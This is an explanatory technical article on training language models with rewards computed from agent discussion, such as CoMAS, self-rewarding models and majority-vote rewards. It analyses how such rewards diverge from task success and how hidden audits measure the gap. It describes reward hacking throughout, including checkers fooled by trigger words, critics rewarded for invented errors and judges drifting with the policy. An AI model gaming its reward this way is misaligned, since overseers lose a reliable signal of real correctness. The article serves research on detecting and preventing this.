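# Rewards Computed from Agent Discussion, and How They Part from Task Success in Self-Rewarding Language-Model Training

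## What is a reward computed from agent discussion?

A reward computed from agent discussion, or interaction-derived reward, is a number used to train a language model. It comes entirely from what models say about one another's work, without an answer key. One model proposes a solution to a problem, another criticises it, and another reads both and gives a mark. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers that earn high marks. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a training method on such marks in *CoMAS* (Co-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems). The question is whether models trained this way get better at solving problems or only at earning high marks.

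Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The model writes several answers to a prompt, something scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy because it is mathematically a probability distribution over outputs. One widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the normalized reward is about +1.7 for that answer and about −0.6 for each of the others. If all four earn the same reward, the weights don't change.

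So training passes any scoring errors on to the model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### Where the score comes from

In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against unit tests. This check is independent of the agents and supplies the ground truth. Task accuracy is the share of solutions it marks correct. Verifiers make mistakes too. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker in the survey rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

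For tasks such as summarising or giving advice, developers usually base the reward on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and its prediction becomes the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, since truthfulness, tone, safety and many other qualities are reduced to a single number.

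Both sources need people, or at least people's answers, and researchers have several reasons for wanting to do without them. One is cost. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call large-scale labelling for reinforcement learning increasingly impractical. Another is that many tasks have no answer that a program could check. Xue and colleagues present their method as suitable for such tasks, although their 2,000 training questions came from mathematics, coding and science, where answers exist. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also argue that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, which human preferences cannot supply. A replacement judge could supply it only if it kept improving without outside correction, and they expect the improvement to level off.

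Their replacement was to have the model score its own answers. They started from Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples drawn from human-written data. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt, then was prompted to give each one up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, then made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring answer and less likely to produce the other. The resulting model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

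A judge is a model whose verdict on an answer serves as a reward, and it is reference-free if it is not shown a correct answer. Before training on its own verdicts, this judge ranked pairs of answers as humans did 78.7% of the time, and after two rounds of that training it did so 81.7% of the time. Over the same rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its average answer also grew to more than twice its original length, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with known answers, fell from 60.27% to 57.70%.

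Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts had little to do with such problems, which is plausible, and their blind comparison on 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4. Still, the model earned better marks and judged more like humans without improving on tasks that have an answer key, which is the pattern that matters here. The researchers left open whether reward hacking, in which reward rises without progress towards the intended goal, can happen in their set-up. They also found the judge sensitive to wording. An earlier version of the model had 65.1% agreement with human rankings under one marking instruction and 26.6% under another.

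Zuo and colleagues count votes instead of marking answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most frequent final answer as correct. Each answer that matches it gets a majority-vote reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the method raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 12.9% to 40.2% by training on the competition's own questions with the answers withheld. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's score fell by 1.4 points.

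At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, but Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were right. A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. They call this a "Lucky Hit".

However, the 92% figure does not establish that training pushes the model towards correct answers. The untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only about a sixth of the total. When that answer is wrong, about 11 of the 64 samples wrongly earn a 1, any correct samples wrongly earn a 0, and the remaining 50 or so wrong samples correctly earn a 0. Roughly four in five rewards are then correct, even though training reinforces only a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement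 Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels can be relied on.

Voting also requires answers that can match. Two programs rarely match line for line, and when Xue and colleagues ran the majority-vote method for comparison, they had to use dummy rewards for the coding and science questions. Criticism doesn't require matching answers, since a critic can comment on any text. In CoMAS, a solver answers, an evaluator looks for faults, and a scorer gives the exchange a score that determines the rewards for both the solver and the evaluator.

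A reward is interaction-derived only if it is computed from the discussion itself. In the same comparison, a method called MAPoRL trained its agents in debates but took the reward from a verifier that had the answers, so its reward was not interaction-derived.

### The reward and the aim

In a class without an answer sheet, students could solve a problem, mark one another's solutions, and win a prize for high marks. The teacher wants correct solutions, and correct solutions will get high marks as long as the students can recognise them and mark accordingly. But the prize depends only on the marks, which students can also raise through neat handwriting, a confident tone, or a shared understanding that everyone will mark generously.

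Let r be the reward of an answer and r\* its ground truth, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Training raises the average of r over the answers that the policy produces, while task accuracy is the average of r\* over those answers. The two averages rise together only to the extent that the answers training makes more likely are correct. The update doesn't use r\*, so the average reward can rise while accuracy rises, stays the same or falls. The reward is a proxy, and Goodhart's law describes the general problem with proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

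Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for reward models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell, following the curve d(α − β log d). Here α and β are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO-type training, the kind that self-rewarding models use. More data helps slowly, since the attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number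 of comparisons, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

These curves do not apply directly to agents that score one another. Gao and colleagues kept their small reward models fixed while the policy changed, whereas CoMAS also trains the agents that give the scores.

### Noise, bias and drift

Marks can be wrong in ways that have quite different consequences for training, and discussions of reward hacking often run them together.

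A judge's errors are noise if they depend only on whether an answer is correct. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers (its true-positive rate) and 30% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). The difference, 0.5, is the judge's discrimination. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the 30% acceptance rate common to all answers. The remaining signal still favours correct answers, but it is half as large as it would be with a perfect judge. At a discrimination of zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below zero, training favours wrong answers.

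Some models can learn well even when many of the rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a discrimination of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where the theory predicts only slower learning, so the tolerance depends on the model.

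Noise does not easily explain why the gold score would ever fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, though by less than the score does. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors have heavier tails than quality, so that a few answers get enormous undeserved scores, quality can fall as selection narrows to the very highest scores. A scale with a fixed maximum leaves little room for such large errors.

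A bias that all the students share remains however many of them check an answer. If the whole class has learned the same wrong formula, it will accept the wrong result. This kind of error depends on some property of the answer and is present before any training starts. Majority voting has the same weakness. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a majority can reflect a systematic mistake.

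When language models are the judges, the property can be very superficial. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B accepted responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. Judges' errors overlap, so adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Nine leading models together amounted to about two independent votes. All four agents in the main CoMAS experiment start from the same 3-billion-parameter model, so their errors probably overlap at least as much.

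If the prizes run for a whole year, marks that went with correctness in September may no longer do so in June, because the students have learned what their markers like. This is called drift: the reward becomes wrong because the policy trains on it. A judge's bias may hardly matter at first, if few answers have the property that triggers it, and then matter a great deal once training has multiplied those answers. In a controlled test on arithmetic tasks, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, accuracy did not collapse like this, because the model never learned to exploit it. The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the eventual damage. It matters more whether the policy can produce the trigger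 often enough, and gain enough reward from it, for training to reinforce it.

The reward can drift from task success even without a crude trigger. One reference-free judge in the survey correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Training is supposed to make the policy stronger, so a judge that looked adequate at the start may later accept most wrong answers. However, Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how far such one-off checks understate the problem.

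When the policy supplies its own reward, the judge also changes during training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round under a majority-vote reward. Wang and colleagues describe the general case as co-adaptation, in which the policy and evaluator often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Checking the judge against ground truth before training can measure its noise and expose at least some of its bias. Detecting drift requires repeating the check during training, on the policy's current answers.

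## How does a discussion become a number that trains a model?

In CoMAS, the models being trained also score the answers, so the reward rules shape the answers and, less directly, the scoring. Xue and colleagues published these rules with their prompts and settings, so a reader can trace one answer from the question to the weight update.

### The discussion

The four agents in the main experiment start as copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Xue and colleagues give each agent its own weights, so the copies diverge as each trains on its own outputs. The 2,000 training tasks consist of 600 of the harder problems from a collection of competition mathematics, 600 programming tasks, and 800 questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

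The four agents discuss each task for eight rounds. Each round consists of a solution, an evaluation and a score, and the training program picks an agent at random for each step.

The solver receives the question and the recent discussion, and writes a step-by-step solution. For a science question, the solution must end with a decimal number in a box. The evaluator receives the same material plus the new solution, and is prompted to identify and explain "every possible error and defect". Xue and colleagues chose this wording because language models tend to agree with whatever they read. The scorer then receives the question, the solution and the evaluation. It writes a brief reason and a score of 1, 2 or 3 inside tags, so that a program can extract the number.

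The discussion history keeps only the solutions and evaluations from the last two rounds, not the scores. A later solver can therefore fix a mistake that an evaluator found, but it isn't shown which earlier answers scored well. The scorer doesn't get the history. It sees one solution at a time, with one evaluator's objections, so it never compares two solutions to the same question.

Random selection gives each agent similar amounts of practice as solver, evaluator and scorer. It also lets agents score their own solutions. If the draws are independent, as the published formula implies, the scorer is the agent that wrote the solution in one case out of four, and a single agent fills all three roles in one case out of sixteen. This overlap matters less because the prompts don't name the author of a solution and the agents are identical copies at the start of training.

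### Who earns what

The prompt defines the three scores as follows. A 3 means the solution is completely correct and none of the evaluator's objections holds. A 2 means some minor objections hold but the solution is still correct overall. A 1 means at least one objection is fatal and leads directly to a wrong answer.

Each definition combines a verdict on the solution with a verdict on the criticism, and none covers the ordinary case where the solution is wrong but the evaluator misses the real mistake and objects to something harmless. A 3 doesn't fit because the solution is wrong, and a 1 doesn't fit because none of the objections identifies the fatal mistake. If the scorer hasn't found the mistake itself, it will probably give the wrong solution a 3, the highest score, because the evaluator's objections fail.

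From the score s, CoMAS computes two rewards:

- solver's reward = (s − 1)/2
- evaluator's reward = 1 − solver's reward = (3 − s)/2

A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the evaluator 0, a score of 1 does the reverse, and a score of 2 gives each of them 0.5. Xue and colleagues call this a zero-sum game because whatever one side gains, the other loses. They intend it to encourage both correct solutions and critical evaluations. In their tests, the method did worse than no training when they removed either the evaluation or the scoring.

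How well these incentives work depends on the scorer. If it could always tell a valid objection from an invalid one, an evaluator would earn the full reward only by finding a real, fatal error, and a solver would do best by being right. With a fallible scorer, an invented error earns as much as a real one if the scorer accepts it. Even a minor objection can raise an evaluator's reward. An evaluator that finds nothing wrong with a correct solution can expect 0, while one that raises a quibble about rounding may get 0.5, lowering the solver's reward.

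The two roles' rewards always add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 whether the solutions are good or bad, and it can't show whether the agents are improving.

The method allows several evaluations of each solution, but the main experiment uses one. Each solution's reward therefore depends on a single critic and a single scorer, so the same solution could earn 0 or 1 depending on which objections the critic raises.

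The scorer's own reward is 0 if the program can extract a valid score and −1 if it can't, regardless of whether the score is right. Xue and colleagues want scorers to stay neutral, with good reason, since a scorer that got more reward for high marks would soon give high marks to everything. But a scorer that checks every line of a solution also gets no more reward than one that picks a valid score at random.

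Scoring can improve only as a side effect of what an agent learns as a solver or an evaluator. The agent uses the same weights for all three roles, so learning in those two also changes how it scores. Practice at chemistry problems may well make it better at recognising wrong chemistry answers. Practice at writing objections that scorers accept may also change its judgement, but it isn't obvious whether for better or worse.

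### A copper wire

Xue and colleagues print part of one discussion to show how the procedure works. The problem is to find the length in centimetres of a copper wire with a density of 8.96 g/cm³, a diameter of 0.25 mm and a mass of 22 g.

The volume is 22/8.96, or about 2.455 cm³. The radius is 0.0125 cm, so the cross-section has an area of π × 0.0125², or about 0.000491 cm². Dividing the volume by the area gives a length of about 5,002 cm, or 50 metres. The agents gave three answers:

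| Solver's answer (cm) | Distance from 5,002 cm | Score | Solver's reward | Evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.14 | about 99% too short | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5000 | 0.04% too short | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4840 | about 3% too short | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The nearly exact answer received half as much reward as the answer that was about 3% off. The written evaluations and reasons make it fairly clear how this happened.

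The solver that got 49.14 had converted 0.125 mm into 0.125 cm, which made the radius ten times too large and the area a hundred times too large. The evaluator found this mistake, but it also listed several that didn't exist and claimed that the corrected calculation would give 49.14 again. The scorer correctly gave a 1, but cited an incorrect value of π as the reason instead of the radius. The evaluator got the full reward even though only one item on its list was valid, and the reward didn't distinguish that item from the others.

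In the next round the solver used the correct radius, perhaps with help from the discussion, and got 5000. The evaluator objected to an unnecessary unit conversion and raised points about rounding, but concluded that 5000 was correct. The scorer treated these points as minor mistakes and gave a 2, so the solver lost half of its reward even though the evaluator had endorsed its answer.

The solver that got 4840 had the right method and radius but miscalculated the area as 0.00050685 cm². The evaluator wrote down the correct area, but in a confused argument that the area needed squaring, and finished with a length of 2.38 cm. The scorer rejected the whole argument, declared the solution completely correct and gave a 3. The solver's reward was higher because the rest of the evaluation was so bad that the scorer dismissed the one correction that mattered.

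A verifier that allowed an error of 1% would accept only 5000, and one that allowed 5% would accept both 5000 and 4840. Neither would rank 4840 above 5000. The scorer could not detect the inconsistency because it received each solution separately. This is a single discussion, printed as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often CoMAS puts answers in the wrong order.

### From rewards to weights

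After the discussions, each agent has a store of its own outputs, with solutions, evaluations and scores mixed together. Each output is stored with its prompt and reward. The training algorithm must then determine which outputs to make more likely.

GRPO would need several answers to the same prompt, and the discussions don't supply them, since the history in the prompt changes from round to round. Xue and colleagues therefore use an algorithm from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, which compares each output with the whole batch. It first adjusts the reward for how far the agent has moved from its starting model:

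A = r − β × (KL term)

r is the output's reward, and β sets how strongly moving away is penalized. The method then normalizes A the way GRPO normalizes rewards, but uses the average and standard deviation of the whole batch. The result is called the advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The three copper-wire rounds can serve as a miniature batch, if one imagines that a single agent wrote all nine outputs. The solvers earned 0, 0.5 and 1, the evaluators earned 1, 0.5 and 0, and the three scorers earned 0 each. The average is 1/3 and the standard deviation about 0.41. The solution that reached 4840 gets an advantage of +1.63, the one that reached 5000 gets +0.41, and the one that reached 49.14 gets −0.82. The reward for 4840 was twice the reward for 5000, but the push towards it is four times as strong. (The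 real calculation averages over tokens, the word fragments that make up a text, so longer outputs count for more and the numbers would come out differently.)

All three scorers also end up with an advantage of −0.82. Their reward of 0 was supposed to be neutral, but it is below the average of a batch that also contains solutions and evaluations. When every possible output for a prompt gets the same advantage, though, the updates cancel on average, because each output's probability is pushed down in proportion to how often it comes up and the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The remaining effects are a stronger push against unreadable scores and some random noise in the weights that the agent uses for judging. Neither effect makes an accurate score more likely than an inaccurate one.

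Comparing each solution with the whole batch has a similar effect when questions differ in difficulty. If nearly every solution to an easy question earns a 3, the algorithm reinforces nearly all of them, whereas GRPO would barely distinguish between them. This too adds noise more than a consistent direction.

Hu and colleagues argue that comparison within small groups has worse problems. When all the answers in a group earn similar rewards, their standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it inflates trivial differences. They also trained a model on 30 competition problems, once with GRPO and once with their own algorithm. GRPO reached 95.0% on those problems and 0.0% on the following year's competition, while their algorithm reached 71.0% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts at each new problem, GRPO scored 0.4% and their algorithm scored 40.0%.

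In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a chat model against a fixed reward model that had learned from about 700,000 human preference pairs. With GRPO, the reward rose quickly, but the model also moved quickly away from its starting point, which they take as a sign of reward hacking. Their own algorithm moved the model much less and reached almost the same benchmark score, 46.7 against GRPO's 46.8.

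CoMAS may not show the same restraint, partly because the reward model in that experiment stayed fixed. Hu and colleagues also include a penalty in their reward for moving away from the original model. The CoMAS formula contains the same penalty, but its weight is set to 0.0, so nothing penalizes an agent for moving towards a style of answer that the scorers favor, however far that style is from how the original model wrote. Other settings slow this movement but don't limit how far it can go. The learning rate is only one millionth, the agents go through the training data once, and a cap removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in a single update.

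When the penalty is zero, every token in an output also gets the same advantage. In the solution that reached 4840, training would reinforce the wrong area as strongly as the correct conversion from millimetres.

### Other ways to make the number

CoMAS takes its questions from existing collections. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write them too. A single copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct plays a Proposer, which writes questions, a Solver, which answers them, and a Judge, which scores both. No critic reviews the answers before the Judge does, so the Judge has to find any mistakes itself. Its instructions reserve scores of 1 to 3 out of 10 for answers with any factual, logical or calculation error, and 8 to 10 for flawless ones.

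Half of the Solver's reward comes from the Judge's score and half from correct formatting. The Proposer's reward has three equal parts: the Judge's score for the question's quality, a difficulty reward, and formatting. The difficulty reward is 1 minus the average score of the Solver's answers. For a question with full marks for quality and formatting, the Proposer's reward is about 0.73 if the Solver's answers average 0.8, and about 0.93 if they average 0.2.

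This is meant to produce questions that challenge the Solver. However, the Proposer earns the same 0.93 if the Judge marks correct answers wrong. Chen and colleagues recognise that a difficulty reward alone could favour unsolvable questions, so they add the quality score. They also discard any question with a quality score below 0.7. But the same Judge gives that score, so a question that confuses the Judge can pass both tests.

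The Judge is rewarded only for formatting, much like the scorer in CoMAS. Unlike in CoMAS, Chen and colleagues compute a separate average reward for each role, so a well-formatted verdict isn't marked down for earning less than a good solution. Their tests of the Judge's training are hard to interpret. The average benchmark score fell from 59.87 to 57.24 when they stopped training the Judge, but only to 59.44 when they removed the formatting reward, even though the Judge is trained only on formatting. Some of the difference may be due to chance.

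The training uses no ground truth. Most of Chen and colleagues' runs start with 967 questions from existing training sets, and the researchers withheld the answers. Ground truth would be easiest to add for these questions. For questions that the Proposer invents, someone or something would first have to work out the correct answer.

In both methods, the judge learns to judge only by accident. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) set out to change that in *J-Zero*. Their Challenger writes tasks and gets a higher reward when the Solver scores badly, with deductions for repetitive or badly formatted tasks. The Solver's reward is a score from the Judge, a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters that scores without any discussion, so the reward is not interaction-derived in the way the CoMAS reward is. The Judge is also an off-the-shelf model, so preferences from outside the loop affect the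 scores from the start, even though Chu and colleagues describe the method as starting from zero data.

After each round of training for the other two, the Judge trains on pairs of answers in which one is supposed to be better. If the Judge picked the better answer itself, it would reinforce its own biases. Chu and colleagues instead decide the order by how the answers came about. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other kind, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger assembles the results. The assembled answer ranks above the Solver's answer to the whole task in one go. For each pair, the Judge minimises

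−log σ(J(better) − J(worse))

where J is the Judge's raw score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the Judge scores the supposedly better answer well above the other.

These pairs train the Judge correctly only if the answer labeled better is in fact better. To check this, Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the loop, to compare the answers in each pair, and left out ties. It rated the Solver's answer higher than the Challenger's in 87.9% of pairs at first, and in about 66% later. It rated the assembled answer higher in only 21.1% of pairs in the first iteration, so by this measure roughly four out of five of those pairs taught the Judge the wrong order. That figure passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70 to 80%.

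Chu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pair complement each other, with one reliable early and the other late. That is reasonable, but the Judge trains on both kinds from the start, including the pairs that are mostly in the wrong order. Retraining the Judge does seem to help overall, since a run with a frozen Judge ended 1.66 points lower on benchmarks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones. However, Claude's preferences are another model's verdicts, not ground truth. For tasks with a definite answer, an answer key or a program could determine which answer in a pair is better, and the Judge would then learn from correctness.

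MAPoRL does use an outside signal of correctness. In *MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), several models answer a question independently and then discuss it over several turns. A verifier scores the answers, and those scores are the core of every agent's reward. The verifier is itself a model, trained to estimate whether an answer is correct using school mathematics problems and questions about whether one statement follows from another, both with known answers. Those known answers are used only to train the verifier, so the agents' rewards depend on its estimates, which can be wrong. Xue and colleagues replaced this model with an answer-key verifier in their comparison, so the rewards in their version are closer to ground truth than those in the original.

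In MAPoRL, Park and colleagues also reward agents for their effect on the discussion, with incentives for revising an answer and for persuading others. CoMAS also rewards persuasion, because an evaluator gets a higher reward when its objections convince the scorer. But MAPoRL also uses a judge trained on known answers to score the discussion's outcome. In CoMAS, an evaluator that convinces the scorer with an objection to a correct solution receives its full reward, and no later step removes it.

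## How is the gap between reward and task success measured?

The rewards in CoMAS don't record whether a solution was correct, so only a check from outside the discussion can show how often the agents reward right answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used such a check, called a hidden audit, to test models that train on their own verdicts. The judge accepts or rejects each audited answer as it would in training, and a ground-truth check marks the same answer right or wrong.

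### Keeping the audit hidden

Zhou's models answered school word problems, and their final answers were checked against the published ones. The published answers never appeared in a prompt to the policy or the judge and never affected a reward. The questions used for this check came from a test set that the models did not train on. For programming tasks, unit tests replaced the published answers, and a script searched every prompt to the judge for leaks.

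These rules keep the two verdicts independent. A judge that saw the key could compare answers, and its pass rate would not measure how well it judges without one. If training rewarded the policy for passing the check, the policy could learn to exploit the check's mistakes, and the audit could no longer detect that exploitation. The audit needs separate questions because a model can memorise the answers it trained on. If developers keep whichever version of a model did best in the audit, its score partly reflects luck, so they need fresh questions for the final measurement.

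In every other respect, the judge should work as it does in training. For CoMAS, an evaluator therefore has to criticise each solution before a scorer marks it. The audit should use only the solver's reward, because the solver's and evaluator's rewards always average 0.5. Someone also has to decide which of the three scores count as acceptance. Both 2 and 3 qualify on a literal reading of the scorer's instructions.

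### What makes up the gap

Let a be the task accuracy, T the judge's true-positive rate and F its false-positive rate. The judge accepts a share T of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = aT + (1 − a)F

Subtracting a gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T)

Here 1 − T is the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Accepting wrong answers raises the gap and rejecting correct ones lowers it, so the errors can cancel. If 40% of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 30% of the correct ones, both terms equal 0.12 and the gap is zero, even though the judge is wrong about 24 of every 100 answers.

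Since the pass rate F can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the policy's accuracy. The gap can reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. No measurement could contradict this ceiling, because a pass rate can't go above 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It becomes falsifiable if a is the accuracy before training, because the ceiling then assumes that training doesn't lower accuracy. In Zhou's main experiment, accuracy barely changed, and the gap reached 73.5 points, below the ceiling of 79.1.

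Zhou also treats (1 − a)F, measured before training, as a warning sign. It is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and training can reinforce those answers from the start.

### From verdicts to learning

The gap is the difference between average reward and average task success, but training depends on how rewards differ between answers. Adding the same amount to every reward would widen the gap without affecting training, because the algorithm would subtract that amount before using the rewards. To find out whether training on a reward improves task success, one has to work out how accuracy changes when the policy shifts slightly towards rewarded answers.

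For a single question, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives the answer y. Tilting the policy means multiplying each probability by e^(λr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's reward and λ is a small positive number, then rescaling the probabilities so they add up to 1. This is a natural model of training. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the tilted policy exactly maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

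For small λ, e^(λr) is approximately 1 + λr. After rescaling, with r̄ as the average reward,

new probability of y ≈ π(y) × [1 + λ(r(y) − r̄)]

Accuracy is the average of the ground truth r\*. Multiplying both sides by r\*(y) and adding up over all answers gives

change in accuracy ≈ λ × average of (r − r̄)r\* = λ × Cov(r, r\*)

The covariance is positive if correct answers tend to get above-average rewards. With a yes/no judge, a share aT of all answers is both correct and accepted, so

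Cov(r, r\*) = aT − a × (pass rate) = a(1 − a)(T − F)

The last factor is the judge's discrimination. a(1 − a) is largest when the policy gets the question right half the time. It is zero when the policy always or never gets it right, because there is then no mix of right and wrong answers for a tilt to reweight.

Several published results contain a form of this identity. Khalaf and colleagues prove it for rewards converted to percentiles, using a method that draws several answers and picks one at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the reward. Gaikwad (2025) derives it in a working paper, *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, for a tilt that changes the mix of questions instead of the answers. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) has an exact version for tilts of any size, which replaces λr with the factor by which the tilt multiplies each answer's probability.

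Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same product, a(1 − a)(T − F), from the training algorithm with a penalty for large steps. The product is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when the algorithm normalises them. In plain GRPO the factor a(1 − a) is squared, so learning slows even more on very easy and very hard questions. The direction of learning still depends only on the sign of the discrimination. They tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when discrimination was positive and fell when it was negative.

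### Three judges

Suppose a policy gives 100 answers to a question and 40 of them are correct. A lenient judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. After training, the lenient judge has drifted and accepts 90% of both. A harsh judge accepts 50% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate | Gap (points) | Discrimination | Covariance |
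|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 36 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 72% | +32 | 0.30 | 0.072 |
| Lenient, after drift | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 90% | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsh | 20 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 23% | −17 | 0.45 | 0.108 |

The harsh judge's pass rate is much lower than the policy's accuracy, yet training with this judge improves accuracy the most. With λ = 0.1, accuracy rises by about 1.1 points under the harsh judge, 0.7 under the lenient one and not at all after the drift. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, raises the harsh judge's effect slightly, from 1.5 to 1.6 times the lenient judge's.

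Counting correct verdicts would be no better a test. The lenient judge gives 60 correct verdicts, accepting 36 correct answers and rejecting 24 wrong ones. A judge that rejected every answer would also give 60, even though its verdicts would be useless for training.

The gap can widen while training improves accuracy. A tilt raises the pass rate by λ times the variance of the reward, which for the lenient judge is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. With λ = 0.1, the pass rate rises by 2 points and accuracy by 0.7, so the gap grows by 1.3 points. Gaikwad's general condition is that the gap grows whenever the reward's error, r − r\*, has a positive covariance with the reward. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking unless accuracy has stopped improving.

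### Where the formula stops working

The covariance describes only one small training step. The policy's answers change after that step, so accuracy and both acceptance rates need to be measured again. The lenient judge's discrimination later falls to zero, which can't be predicted from its covariance of 0.072.

With graded rewards, the covariance can change sign even if the judge never changes. Khalaf and colleagues showed this with 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the reward equal to true quality except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher reward meant lower quality. As they selected more strongly for reward, true quality rose and then fell. A fixed yes/no judge can't cause this reversal through tilting alone, because tilting raises the probability of all accepted answers by the same factor. Real training can raise some accepted answers more than others, so it may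 come to favour one kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts.

The derivation also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. In a neural network, all answers depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one answer changes the probabilities of many others, including answers to other questions.

The effect of shared weights may be large. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on random rewards, which have zero covariance with correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for ground-truth rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. Training may have amplified a useful habit that the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while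 Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. A rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a reward carried information, so a comparison run with random rewards is worthwhile.

Judges with equal discrimination don't always produce equally good models either. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, a judge with positive discrimination eventually brings the policy to the same accuracy as a perfect judge would, but more slowly. But Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments at a discrimination of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Training is finite, so slower learning can mean a worse model.

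### Precision and the base rate

Gupta and Joshi note that practitioners get conflicting advice about whether to prioritise a judge's precision or maximise its discrimination. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It is 87% (20/23) for the harsh judge, 50% for the lenient one, and 40% after the drift.

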